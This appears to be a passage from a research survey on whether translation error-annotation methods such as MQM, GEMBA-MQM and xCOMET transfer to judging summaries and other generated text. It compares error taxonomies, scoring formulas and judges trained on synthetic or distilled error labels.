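The result is clear only for one prompt on one model from 2023. Leiter and Eger suspect that GEMBA-MQM, which Kocmi and Federmann wrote for GPT-4, is too complex for the open models they used but not for GPT-4. They could not confirm this because they did not run their simple prompts on GPT-4. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because Platypus2 could handle the same prompt on translation. For English–German translations from WMT's 2023 data, GEMBA-MQM beat the best scoring prompt on any model (0.391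 against 0.375).

The wording of the prompt is a bigger unknown. Leiter and Eger's appendices contain their scoring templates but no summary version of GEMBA-MQM, so readers can't tell how much of the prompt's extensive translation material they removed. In the variant printed in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, one demonstration includes the explanation that the German translation leaves out the phrase "the account holder". That is an error in a translation, but a summary can often drop such a detail. Changing "translation" to "summary" in the instructions would leave this demonstration in place, and demonstrations strongly affected what judges marked in the English–Russian experiments described earlier.

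Leiter and Eger also limited the models' answers to 180 tokens (words or pieces of words). If this limit applied to GEMBA-MQM too, it could have cut off long lists of errors.

A correlation with the final score also can't show whether the problem lies in the errors the judge marked or in the arithmetic that turns those marks into a score. The human scores for SummEval average several aspects of quality, and those for Seahorse combine the answers to several questions about each summary. A model could find every factual error and still disagree with raters who cared most about whether the summary covered the main point.

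This mismatch probably doesn't fully explain the poor results either. For the Wikipedia summaries, annotators judged factuality, relevance and readability with reference to MQM, and the contest's organisers computed the human scores with an MQM-like formula. GEMBA-MQM still reached only 0.12 there. The method remains untested with error categories and demonstrations written for summaries.

### Which prompt patterns held and which broke

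Some models did best with the same answer format on both tasks. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, and Platypus2 nearly always did best when they answered with a number. Tower, which is the same size as Orca and was tuned for translation, did best on all 11 test sets when it reasoned first and answered in words. But its best prompt offered "catastrophic", "indifferent" and "marvelous" on all eight translation sets, and "bad", "neutral" and "good" on all three summary sets.

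One complete prompt, a casually worded request for a judgment on a scale from −100 to 100, also transferred well. Of the nine prompts that Leiter and Eger tested on new data, it worked best for Platypus2 on four of six translation sets and one of two summary sets.

No pattern suited every model, though. Leiter and Eger looked at the 2% of prompts with the highest correlations on each task. Llama 3 70B answered in words for 90.2% of its top prompts, and Orca for only 8%. So a prompt that works on one model may work poorly on another, even with the same summaries.

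To measure stability more generally, they ranked the alternatives for one part of the prompt, then changed another part and checked how much the ranking changed. The ranking of output formats stayed fairly stable when the prompt asked for reasoning first instead of an immediate answer, with a Kendall correlation of 0.65 between the two rankings. The ranking of the 24 ways of asking was much less stable.

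Some changes in output format affected the ranking of models much more than others. Switching from a scale of 0 to 100 to one of −100 to 100 barely changed the ranking, but switching from the plain labels to the dramatic ones changed it a lot. The format also affected which tasks looked easy. Moving from a scale of 0 to 5 to one of −5 to 5 left the order of the tasks almost unchanged, while some other changes scrambled or even reversed it. Two researchers using different output formats could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether LLM judges handle summaries better than translations.

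Some of this instability may come from unusable answers. In the second round, the researchers could not extract a score from 22.3% of the answers to prompts without demonstrations, so they filled each gap with the average score for that prompt. To choose a prompt for a new task, they recommend looking at a pattern's median result across many combinations, because the median predicted later performance better than the other summary figures they tried.

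### Trained metrics on summaries

xCOMET was the best translation judge in Leiter and Eger's experiment, but two of its three summary correlations were below 0.15 and one was negative. Part of the drop is artificial, because its training data included some of the translation test material and so inflated the starting point. Yet it also fell on the newly annotated Eval4NLP data, from between 0.30 and 0.47 on translations to 0.22 on summaries. BARTScore, an older metric that has no training on human quality judgments, reached 0.42 on the same summaries.

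In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper fall across six Indian languages. Two native speakers per language rated outputs from several systems on a five-point scale. The researchers discarded texts on which the two disagreed strongly, leaving 2,571 summaries and 2,604 translations. xCOMET's Pearson correlation with these ratings was 0.29 for translation adequacy and 0.33 for translation fluency. For summaries, it was between −0.03 and −0.01 on all four aspects rated (faithfulness, focus, coverage and coherence).

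COMET, an earlier metric that predicts a quality score without marking spans, transferred to summaries much better in the same study, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.34 on translations and 0.20 to 0.25 on summaries. But ROUGE-2, which simply counts shared word pairs, did about as well as COMET on faithfulness, focus and coverage after the researchers picked the best of 48 ROUGE settings. COMET was clearly better only on coherence.

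Perhaps COMET holds up on summaries because it compares the output with a human-written reference. A metric that can detect whether two short texts mean the same thing may work about as well on summaries as on translations. Comparing a summary with a whole article is a different task, because a summary omits most of the article by design.

*VoxSumm* (Jeon, Maltais and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Its models turned spoken news articles into one-sentence summaries in another language. When the researchers gave xCOMET a human-written summary but not the article, its scores had an overall Pearson correlation of 0.66 with human ratings in ten languages.

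The figure isn't comparable with the correlations above, since it may be based on averages, which are easier to predict than individual ratings. In the same test, BERTScore reached 0.77 by measuring how similar two texts are in meaning, using a general language model that wasn't trained on translation errors. xCOMET's training on such errors therefore brought no visible benefit here.

Even with a reference, results for individual summaries can be weak. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, also left out the article and used COMET to compare machine summaries with human-written ones in eight languages. They deliberately damaged a third of the summaries, for example by swapping names or shuffling sentences, because the human ratings had otherwise clustered too closely. COMET was often the best metric they tried, but its correlations with human ratings ranged only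 from 0.07 to 0.35 across four groups of languages. Correlations for their one LLM judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro with the annotators' instructions, ranged from 0.03 to 0.16.

So a trained translation metric is still somewhat useful for judging summaries if someone supplies a good human summary to compare with. That requirement makes it much less appealing, because a reference-free judge doesn't need anyone to write that summary. These studies all tested only the metrics' scores, not whether the spans that xCOMET marks in a summary correspond to real errors.

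### Newer models

A natural next step would be to repeat Leiter and Eger's GEMBA-MQM test with a stronger model. In a similar test, Kulkarni and colleagues asked several newer models to score both translations and summaries. DeepSeek-V3 did best overall, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.38 on translations and 0.23 to 0.29 on summaries. In Leiter and Eger's data, by contrast, simple scoring prompts did better on summaries than on translations. But Kulkarni and colleagues report GEMBA results only for translation, and they cite the original GEMBA prompt, which asks for a single score, rather than GEMBA-MQM, which asks for a list of errors.

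Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, ran GEMBA-MQM on newer models to test whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make better judges. They used it for translation and measured Pearson correlations on WMT's 2023 data. For summaries they used G-Eval, which asks for ratings of separate aspects, and measured Kendall correlations on SummEval and Eval4NLP.

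OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model with adjustable effort, seemed to benefit from reasoning on translation only:

| Model | English–German translation, GEMBA-MQM (Pearson) | SummEval average, G-Eval (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no reasoning | 0.410 | 0.346 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.471 | 0.335 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 0.517 | 0.333 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.577 | 0.337 |

Larionov and colleagues conclude that o3-mini's kind of reasoning helps more with judging translations than with judging summaries. Their design can't establish this, because the prompt changes along with the task. Extra reasoning might help with translations, whatever the prompt asks for. It might equally help with finding and grading errors in any text, and do little for a model that only has to choose a rating. Separating these explanations would require running both prompts on both tasks, but the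 researchers ran only two of the four combinations. The change from Pearson to Kendall also complicates the comparison.

Comparisons between models within one column are sound. DeepSeek-V3 did better than its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 on English–German translations (0.490 against 0.364) and on the SummEval average (0.399 against 0.351). Since V3 led under both set-ups, its advantage probably doesn't depend on one prompt or task. Within SummEval, though, R1 did better on consistency, which measures whether a summary agrees with its article (0.565 against 0.331). Consistency is the aspect closest to the accuracy errors that translation judges look for, so reasoning may help in judging consistency and hurt in judging other aspects.

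### Grammar correction

Grammar correction is more like translation than summarising is, because the output should keep the whole meaning of the input and a reviewer can point to each change. If judging piece by piece works for any task other than translation, it should work for grammar correction.

Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction*, tested this with prompts written for the task, so their study doesn't show how GEMBA-MQM itself would perform. One prompt had GPT-4 judge a system's individual edits, and another had it judge the whole corrected sentence. They compared both with human judgments of outputs from 12 systems, which also included judgments of edits and of whole sentences.

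GPT-4 agreed more closely with human judgments when it judged whole sentences than when it judged edits. Its Kendall correlation with the human judgments of edits was 0.455 when it judged edits, 0.595 when it judged sentences, and 0.662 when it judged sentences and was told to focus on fluency. With the human judgments of whole sentences, the correlations were 0.395, 0.567 and 0.637, in the same order. When the researchers ranked entire systems instead of individual sentences, the two approaches did about equally well.

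Weaker models had more trouble with the detailed task. GPT-3.5 reached 0.265 when it judged sentences, but its edit-based scores had a slightly negative correlation with the human judgments of edits. Llama 2's edit-based scores were so unstable that the researchers left them out. This fits Leiter and Eger's suspicion that a model can fail on a complicated prompt even if it handles a simple rating well.

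Judging edits still differs from marking errors. An edit is a change the system made, whether good or bad, and an error the system missed leaves no edit to judge. A judge that marked the errors remaining in the corrected sentence might have done better.

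## What counts as an error outside translation, and how errors become a score

A better prompt for summaries would only help if marks can capture what goes wrong in a summary. That depends on three assumptions, all of which hold fairly well for translation:

1. Every defect sits somewhere in the text, so an annotator can highlight it.
2. Researchers can list the possible defects in advance and grade how serious each one is.
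3. A text's quality is what remains after subtracting its defects from a perfect score.

### Missing content

A translation should keep nearly everything in its source, but a summary leaves out most of an article on purpose. An omission from a summary is an error only if the missing point was important, so annotators have to judge importance before they can mark one. They may reasonably disagree, because different readers, such as a pharmacist and a patient, need different things from the same article.

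A missing point also leaves nothing in the summary to highlight. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020) faced both problems when they adapted MQM to news summaries in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*. Their scheme, PolyTope, defines an omission as a missing key point, and annotators record it by copying the missing words from the article. This locates the error in the article, so a judge that can only highlight words in the summary can't report it, and a span F1 computed on the summary can't give credit for finding it.

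Omissions made up a large share of the errors in the data. Three professional language workers annotated ten systems' summaries of 150 news articles, 1,500 in all. The best system, BART, made 254 errors. Of these, 115 were omissions, 135 were "additions" and four were of other kinds, so by this count nearly all of BART's errors concerned the choice of content.

In translation, MQM defines an addition as content that the source lacks. PolyTope uses the term for content from the article that the summary doesn't need, and counts content from outside the article as an inaccuracy. A baseline system that copied the first three sentences of each article made no inaccuracies, but the annotators marked 329 additions. A judge following translation guidelines would accept all the copied sentences as faithful to the source.

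Misplaced emphasis is even harder to locate. Suppose a summary of a drug trial mentions the main result in one clause and the rest describes a side effect. Both points belong in the summary, and no particular phrase is wrong. A PolyTope annotator could record part of the problem by marking some of the surplus detail as an addition, but none of the other taxonomies discussed below has a category that fits.

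### Errors that involve more than one statement

Some errors arise from how statements connect. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) includes two categories for these in its taxonomy of factual errors in summaries. One covers pronouns and other references that point to the wrong thing or to nothing. The other covers false links, such as a wrong cause or a wrong order of events. In one of the paper's examples, the article says that scientists sequence a virus's DNA and later show successful vaccine trials, but the summary puts the trials first. An annotator could equally well highlight the trials, the sequencing or the word "then". The FRANK annotators didn't have to choose, because they labelled whole sentences, with the rest of the summary in view.

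The same problem occurs in reports written from data. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had annotators mark and categorise each accuracy error in computer-written basketball reports. *Generation Challenges* (2021), which describes a competition based on this protocol, includes an example in which most of the errors are easy to locate and correct. The report gives Monday as the day of a game played on Wednesday, and says one team scored 59 points in the first half when it scored 46.

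But the report also says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas played for the other team. The second statement isn't false by itself, but after the first one, readers will assume that Thomas was a Grizzly. The annotators marked "Isaiah Thomas added" as a context error, though the misunderstanding depends just as much on the sentence before it. Another claim, about Thomas's scoring average "on the season so far", is easy to locate but very hard to check, because the data sources give averages for a whole season or figures for a single game.

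Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, needed similar conventions for open-ended writing. Their scheme, Scarecrow, covers paragraphs that continue the opening sentence of a news article. For repetition, annotators mark both the first mention and the repeated text. For other problems, they select the smallest span that contains the problem, which is sometimes several sentences long. The researchers limited the texts to one paragraph, partly because longer texts would introduce errors of larger narrative scope.

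So annotators can usually attach a mark somewhere, but its position depends partly on convention. If a judge and a human notice the same false link but mark opposite ends of it, every matching rule based on overlap counts one false alarm and one missed error. Errors of this kind are also hard to detect automatically. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) compared three metrics with the FRANK labels and found that the metrics generally did worst on errors in references and links. The comparison predates the prompted judges described earlier, so it may not apply to current models.

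### Four taxonomies compared

| Taxonomy | Type of text | What annotators label | Error categories | Is missing content an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyTope | News summaries | Words in the summary, or in the article for omissions | Addition, omission, two kinds of inaccuracy, reversed meaning, word order, word form, duplication | Yes, if it is a key point |
| FRANK | News summaries | Sentences | Wrong relation, participant or circumstance; wrong reference or link; content from outside the article; unintelligible grammar | No |
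| Thomson and Reiter | Basketball reports written from data | Words | Accuracy errors, including wrong numbers, wrong names and misleading context | No |
| Scarecrow | Continuations of news articles | Words, or longer passages | Five language errors, three factual errors, two "reader issues" | No |

Annotators using PolyTope and FRANK found very different rates of factual error in the same kind of text. Both teams used CNN and Daily Mail stories and included BART among their systems. The FRANK annotators found at least one factual error in 27% of BART's summaries. The PolyTope annotators found two inaccuracies in 150 summaries, or about 1%.

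The taxonomies may explain part of the gap, but the teams also used different annotators and probably different articles. FRANK counts a pronoun with no clear antecedent as a factual error, while PolyTope has no category for it. Pagnoni and colleagues also report that errors in references and links made up a larger share of BART's errors than of most other systems' errors. In any case, BART's measured rate of factual errors depends heavily on the list of errors used.

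FRANK gives some support for judging a text piece by piece. In a pilot, annotators who rated the factuality of whole summaries on a scale agreed less than those who judged one sentence at a time. In the final scheme, three crowd workers labelled each of 4,942 sentences. Their agreement on whether a sentence was factual had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a smaller sample, their majority vote matched an expert's judgment with a kappa of 0.86.

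The workers agreed less on the category of error, with a kappa of only 0.39 even among sentences that all three considered wrong. This disagreement matters mainly when a scoring scheme penalizes some categories more than others.

Scarecrow shows how much a single annotator can miss. Ten trained crowd workers marked errors in each paragraph, and Dou and colleagues compared each worker's marks with those of the other nine. For repetition, precision was 0.88 but recall was 0.35. For violations of common sense, such as a company hiring 1,200 engineers for a product launch, precision was 0.17 and recall was 0.02. Recall is low partly because one person is unlikely to mark everything that nine others marked. Still, the researchers describe individual workers as precise but far from thorough, which is why they paid ten workers to mark each paragraph.

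Thorough checking is slow. Reiter and Thomson (2020), in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation*, estimate that an experienced annotator can need 30 minutes to check a 300-word report. A shortcut is to ask people how many errors a sentence contains, without having them mark or explain any. One study asked crowd workers to count the errors in sentences from data reports. When several teams repeated published evaluation experiments, that study's results were the hardest to reproduce, according to Reiter (2023) in *A bad way to measure hallucination*.

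### Marks that aren't defects

Two of Scarecrow's ten categories are for passages that may have nothing wrong with them. Annotators use "needs Google" when they would have to search to verify a claim, and "technical jargon" when a passage requires expertise. Dou and colleagues call these reader issues instead of errors, and found them most often in the paragraphs written by people.

One would expect this of good reporting, which gives readers specific details they may need to look up, such as an obscure artist's name or a power plant's capacity. Subtracting points for such marks would reward vague articles, which leave nothing to look up. Dou and colleagues avoid this by leaving reader issues out when they compare overall error levels. A judge with a less careful taxonomy could easily count "unverifiable claim" as a defect and penalise the better text.

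The remaining eight categories came partly from linguistic analysis and partly from pilot rounds, in which crowd workers marked problems without a fixed set of labels. The researchers then refined the list using 750 annotations by 30 workers. One category on the list, "incoherent", is defined as confusing text that fits none of the other language errors. A leftover category like this makes the list complete, but gives a judge very little guidance on what to look for.

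### How serious is each error?

In PolyTope, annotators choose the type of error and the part of the sentence it affects, and a fixed table determines the severity. For example, leaving out an important number is critical, including an unnecessary number is major, and a wrong word form is always minor. This makes the scores consistent, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between different annotators' scores on a test set of 20 documents.

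But the table doesn't account for context. A wrong death toll and a wrong age for a bystander are both critical errors because both are inaccurate numbers. PolyTope defines a critical error as one that makes the content unfit for use. Yet BART scored highest of the ten systems with 112 critical errors, about three for every four summaries. Either many of the best system's summaries were unfit for use, or some errors graded critical don't meet the definition.

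Scarecrow's annotators choose one of three severity grades for each error, but Dou and colleagues hardly use the grades in their analysis. FRANK has no severity grades.

Errors of different kinds are also hard to compare. Laban, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Negative Distinction*, point out that researchers may not know whether a disfluent text is better or worse than an unfactual one, so they used only pairs whose order is clear. They took existing human annotations and paired texts that had no marked error with texts on the same input that had one. They then checked whether a text generator assigned a higher probability to the better text in each pair. The more often it does, the better the generator should be.

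This method works without severity weights. In one dataset, ten teachers had judged 3,164 machine-written quiz questions, which gave 2,686 usable pairs. The method's ranking of the question-writing systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.65 for the best conventional metric. For ranking summarisers, the method reached 0.70, while two existing metrics reached 0.75.

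So researchers can learn something from error labels even if they can't agree on how heavily to weight each error, but they don't get a score for an individual text. They can't use Laban and colleagues' pairs to tell which of two flawed summaries is better, or which of two clean ones.

### Subtracting errors from a perfect score

Suppose annotators find every error and agree on its severity. The score can still be wrong. In an invented example, a news article has three main points. Researchers tested a blood-pressure drug on 2,000 patients for three years; the drug cut strokes by a third; and bleeding became more common. Two systems summarise it:

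- **Summary A:** "Researchers at two university hospitals gave 2,000 patients either a new blood-pressure drug or a dummy pill for three years."
- **Summary B:** "In a three-year trial with 2,000 patients, a blood-pressure drug cut strokes by a third, but bleeding were more common."

Summary A is accurate and well written, but it leaves out both of the trial's results. Summary B includes them but has one minor grammar error. If annotators mark only what is wrong in the text itself, A scores 0, the best possible score, and B scores −1, even though almost any reader would prefer B.

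Keeping the translation category for omissions doesn't solve this on its own. A would lose points for the missing results, but both summaries would also lose points for every other detail of the article they left out. The category needs a rule for judging how important an omission is, and the scores of A and B would differ mainly because of that rule.

Scarecrow illustrates how little a low error count can show about quality. Dou and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with several settings. When it always chose the most probable next word but received a penalty for repeating words, its paragraphs had as few error marks as those written by professional journalists. Without the repetition penalty, it did worse than the much smaller GPT-2 XL. The low error count doesn't establish that GPT-3 wrote as well as the journalists, because annotators didn't record whether the paragraphs were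 informative or interesting.

### How the Eval4NLP organisers rebuilt MQM

One response is to give points for good content as well as deducting them for errors. Leiter, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models as Explainable Metrics*, did this to produce the human scores for the Eval4NLP contest mentioned in the previous section. They used MQM for the translation half of the contest but changed it considerably for the summaries. Five systems summarised sections of recent Wikipedia articles, and annotators then worked through these steps:

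1. Software splits the source text into numbered sentences, and the researchers treat each sentence as one fact.
2. Annotators rate the relevance of each source sentence by how likely they would be to use it in a summary of their own.
3. They match the parts of the summary to the source sentences they reflect.
4. They mark everything in the summary that the source doesn't support as hallucinated.
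5. They mark language errors under a modified MQM taxonomy.

For the last step, the organisers removed MQM's adequacy category, because a summary shouldn't carry over the whole source. They added a coherence category, which covers unclear references, redundancy, poor structure and changes of meaning. A summary can change the meaning without inventing anything, for instance by joining true facts in the wrong order.

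The organisers combined everything in one formula:

score = 3 × (sum of the relevance ratings of the facts in the summary) + 5 × (hallucinated characters ÷ all characters) + MQM score

The plus sign before the hallucination term is almost certainly a mistake, and the term should be −5 × (hallucinated characters ÷ all characters). The MQM score is zero or negative, so errors lower the total, whereas a plus sign would give a summary extra points for inventing things. The organisers write that bad summaries receive negative scores, and their results suggest that they did treat hallucination as a penalty. Nearly all the judges that did well overall had clearly positive correlations with the hallucination part alone. If the human scores had rewarded hallucination, those judges would have been favouring summaries with more invented content.

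With that correction, the formula ranks the two summaries of the drug trial sensibly. Suppose annotators give the trial description a relevance of 1, the stroke result 3 and the bleeding 2. Summary A covers only the first fact and scores 3 × 1 = 3. Summary B covers all three and scores 3 × 6 − 1 = 17. The table compares this formula with the other methods.

| Scoring method | Summary A (no results) | Summary B (one grammar error) |
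|---|---|---|
| MQM weights, no penalty for omissions | 0 | −1 |
| FRANK, share of factual sentences | 1 | 1 |
| PolyTope | 50 | 97.5 |
| Eval4NLP formula | 3 | 17 |

FRANK rates the two summaries the same because it doesn't count omissions or small grammar mistakes. PolyTope scores B higher because it counts the two results missing from A as critical errors. Its score is 100 × (1 − total penalty ÷ words in the summary), and penalties for minor, major and critical errors have a ratio of 1:5:10. Huang and colleagues' published scores correspond to 2.5 points for a major error and 5 for a critical one, so a minor error would lose half a point. Both summaries have 20 words, so A, with a penalty of 10, scores 50, and B, with a penalty of 0.5, scores 97.5.

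The Eval4NLP weights also have odd consequences. A summary loses one point if a fifth of it is invented, the same penalty as for a minor grammar error. An entirely invented summary would lose only five points, although it would also earn nothing for relevance.

### What the rebuilt score measures

Two annotators independently judged 373 of the summaries. The Kendall correlation between their combined scores was 0.625. It was 0.654 for the relevance and factuality part alone, but only 0.316 for the MQM part, which was taken from translation.

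This is weaker evidence against error marking than it seems. In the same project, where students also annotated the translations, agreement on translations ranged from 0.239 for English–Spanish to 0.480 for English–Chinese, on small samples of 30 to 50 texts. The 0.316 for summaries is within that range, so marking language errors in summaries may be no less reliable than MQM was for translations under the same conditions. Agreement is also easier to reach on the relevance part, because two people who disagree about how important each sentence is will usually still agree that one summary covers more of the source than another.

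The organisers eventually used the labels of just one annotator, who had worked faster and understood the task more consistently. They also discarded the summaries annotated before a discussion that cleared up misunderstandings about the categories, which left 671.

The contest results show that relevance matters most in the formula, and that an entry could win while barely following the human marks for language errors (the MQM part). The winning entry among the smaller models had a Kendall correlation of 0.633 with the full score, 0.600 with relevance, 0.454 with hallucination and only 0.172 with MQM.

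The organisers also included CometKiwi-XXL, a metric trained to judge translations without a reference. Its correlation with the MQM part was 0.163, almost as high as the winner's, but its correlation was −0.065 with relevance and −0.198 with hallucination. The organisers suggest it did comparatively well on the MQM part because its training data included MQM scores. Its training on translations seems to help a little with judging language errors in summaries, but not at all with judging the choice or accuracy of content.

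These figures may also help explain why GEMBA-MQM did so badly on the same summaries in Leiter and Eger's test. The organisers started from MQM, but most of the variation in their scores seems to come from relevance, and a judge that only deducts points gives no credit for relevance.

The leading entries stayed in the same order when the organisers recalculated the results with all three weights set to 1, and again when they divided the relevance sum by the number of sentences in the source. This makes the ranking of judges more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the formula gives any particular summary the right score.

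### Ties

Subtracting points for errors gives every error-free text the same score. This is often acceptable for translation, since two error-free translations of a simple sentence may be equally good, but two error-free summaries can differ greatly in the information they contain.

How often ties occur depends on the taxonomy. Under FRANK, 73% of BART's news summaries contained no factual error. In about 53% of random pairs of these summaries, both would therefore get a perfect score, and a score based on FRANK couldn't rank them. PolyTope produces far fewer perfect scores because it counts poor choice of content as an error. Annotators found only 10 error-free summaries among 150 from SummaRuNNer, which builds summaries from whole sentences of the article.

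The Eval4NLP formula also spreads the scores out. In the organisers' translation data, scores cluster around multiples of five because each major error subtracts five points. Their summary scores run from −25 to 54 without such clusters, because relevance adds information that the error marks don't contain.

The problem will get worse as summarisers improve, because with fewer factual errors, more summaries will reach the perfect score and the method will distinguish fewer of them. PolyTope leaves more room below the perfect score, though not much. Huang and colleagues also had annotators mark the human-written reference summaries, which scored 96.41. Most of the deductions were for content that the article didn't support. For example, one human summary gave the day as Wednesday where the article had only the date, April 1, even though the day could be worked out from a calendar.

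### Text length

A plain sum of penalties grows with length for summaries as it does for translations, so a system can avoid errors by writing almost nothing. If the sum is divided by length, as in PolyTope, adding text can raise the score even when the addition is an error. Suppose the system that wrote Summary A adds a 20-word sentence about the history of one of the hospitals. An annotator would mark the sentence as an addition, a major error with a penalty of 2.5 points. The total penalty rises from 10 to 12.5, but the length doubles, so the score rises from 50 to about 69, even though the summary is no more useful and still doesn't mention the results.

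Similarly, in the real data, the system that copied the first three sentences of each article had a total penalty roughly a fifth higher than that of BertSumExtAbs, which writes its own sentences. But the copying system's summaries were longer, and it ranked one place higher, with a score of 81.96 against 81.52. Huang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.25 and 0.27 between length and score within the output of two systems, and they consider this influence small.

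Scarecrow also adjusts for length by measuring the share of words that annotators highlight. A confused sentence therefore counts for more if the annotator highlights all of it rather than only the word that causes the confusion.

Rewarding content creates a different length problem. Under the Eval4NLP formula, each additional fact can only increase the relevance sum, so a system that copied the entire source would get the maximum. The organisers knew that longer summaries would score higher, and they set the systems' length limits to keep the summaries similar in length. Their alternative formula doesn't remove the bias, because it divides by the number of facts in the source rather than the length of the summary. Anyone who applies the formula to summaries of varying length would also need to correct for length.

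### Marks as a guide to a separate score

Defenders of error annotation can reply that the marks can guide the annotator's own overall score, as in ESA, instead of determining it. An ESA annotator could leave Summary A unmarked and give it 30 out of 100, then mark "were" in Summary B and give it 90. The scores would reflect missing results, poor emphasis and anything else that is hard to highlight. Ties and length would also be less of a problem, since the annotator can take both into account.

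In Kocmi and colleagues' experiment, the annotators' own scores worked better than sums of the errors they marked. The difference would probably be larger for summaries, where the marked errors leave out more of what matters, but the experiment covered only translation.

The drawback is that the marked errors no longer explain the score. If Summary A has no marked errors and a score of 30, a reader can't tell why it did badly, just as with a holistic rating. An LLM judge also has to pick a number again, which listing errors was meant to avoid. The Eval4NLP scheme avoids some of this by having annotators record what a summary covers as well as what is wrong with it, so readers can see where each part of the score comes from. But someone then has to rate every sentence of the source text for relevance, which translation annotators never have to do.

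## Building error judges without human error labels

Translation judges learn what to mark as an error from human error labels. Such labels are scarce for summaries, dialogue and other kinds of text, so researchers have tried several substitutes, each based on a different assumption about what language models can do.

### Written guidelines alone

The simplest substitute for human error labels is to give a model the instructions a human annotator would get. Both *LLMs as Span Annotators* and *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) do this. In the second paper, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark errors in reports on subjects from the weather to ice hockey, without learning from any human-labelled reports. They classify each error as incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading or other.

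This works if the model applies the guidelines as a trained annotator would. But a word like "misleading" leaves a lot to judgment, and a model's threshold for marking an error can be hard to adjust. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that models marked more errors after they were told to be more lenient and shown an example of correct text.

### Errors inserted on purpose

A researcher who puts an error into a correct text already knows where it is and what type it is. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, built a judge from such errors in three steps:

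1. GPT-4 receives a correct sentence and an order for errors, such as two major ones of given types. It paraphrases the sentence, writes a faulty version and explains each error. The paraphrase then serves as the reference, so that the judge can't find errors just by looking for changed words.
2. A version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters trains on 10,000 of these examples. It learns to compare the faulty version with the reference and list each error's location, type, severity and explanation.
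3. The trained judge writes several reports on each output from real systems. GPT-4 checks the reports for ten kinds of failure, such as quoting words that aren't in the text, and the judge trains again on the best ones.

The third step turns GPT-4's answers into a score. A report that lists four errors has 16 fields to check. If one of the four isn't an error, all its fields count as wrong, and if another has the wrong type, one more field is wrong. That leaves 11 of the 16 fields correct.

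The finished judge, InstructScore, marks up to five errors per text and applies the usual MQM weights for major and minor errors. Its training relies on GPT-4 labeling its own errors correctly and on these errors resembling the ones real systems make.

Neither assumption holds completely. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 is asked to introduce a major grammar error into a sentence about writing for educational publications. Instead, it writes that too much detail makes the reader "bored", where the original has "overwhelming". GPT-4's explanation describes a change of meaning, but the error is still labeled as grammar in the training data.

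In *CLFEC* (2026), two people judged whether real and constructed errors in Chinese professional writing looked natural. Each accepted 71.5% of the constructed errors, compared with 79.5% and 89.5% of the real ones. So most constructed errors looked natural to them when judged individually. But the test used equal numbers of each error type, so it can't show whether constructed errors occur in realistic proportions.

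The instructions for inserting errors can also exclude some real defects. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) contains prompts for damaging summaries to a chosen degree to test metrics. They require the damaged summary to be perfectly grammatical and within 10% of the original's length. A judge trained on such summaries would have few examples that ramble or stop halfway.

Xu and colleagues tested InstructScore on translation, descriptions of database facts, image captions, sentences built from given concepts, and dialogue utterances built from keywords. On Chinese–English translation it reached a Kendall correlation of 0.403, close to the 0.428 of a COMET version trained on human ratings. On the keyword task, which it had not been trained on, it reached 0.256, against 0.229 for BLEURT, which was also trained on human ratings. These results are good for a small model trained without human labels.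 However, none of the tasks involved summaries or stories, and in most of them the input largely determines the content of the output, as in translation.

### Labels from a stronger model

A strong model can also label errors that real systems have made, and a smaller model can then train on those labels, a method called distillation. This avoids unnatural errors but depends on the stronger model finding and explaining errors correctly, since the smaller model will also learn the stronger model's mistakes.

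Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TIGERScore*, combined this method with inserted errors. They collected outputs from more than 50 systems on 23 datasets and asked GPT-4 to list the errors. The datasets covered six tasks: summarisation, translation, data-to-text, long answers to questions, maths problems and following instructions. GPT-4 also wrote faulty outputs to cover errors that the systems rarely made. The researchers trained two sizes of Llama 2 on the 42,484 examples that remained after filtering.

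The resulting judge, TIGERScore, needs no reference. For each error it gives the location, the aspect of quality it affects, an explanation with a suggested correction, and a penalty from 0.5 to 5. The final score is the sum of the penalties. GPT-4 had a reference when it labelled the training data, so the researchers removed explanations that relied on the reference.

The larger TIGERScore model had an average Kendall correlation of 0.337 over seven tasks, compared with 0.364 for GPT-4 asked directly and 0.250 for COMET, the best metric that uses a reference. TIGERScore beat GPT-4 on summaries, translation, data-to-text and stories, but its correlation on maths was less than half of GPT-4's. But not all the scores the metrics were meant to predict came from people, because GPT-4 itself had rated the long answers.

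Stories were the only new kind of task on which Jiang and colleagues tested TIGERScore. They also count instruction-following as new material, but the training data included other instruction-following examples. On stories, TIGERScore reached 0.353 and GPT-4 reached 0.257.

The researchers also compared training on errors from real systems, on inserted errors, and on both. The model trained on both had an average correlation about 20% higher than the one trained only on real errors, and 31% higher than the one trained only on inserted errors. Real errors alone therefore worked slightly better than inserted errors alone, and the mixture worked much better than either, although its advantage may come partly from having more examples.

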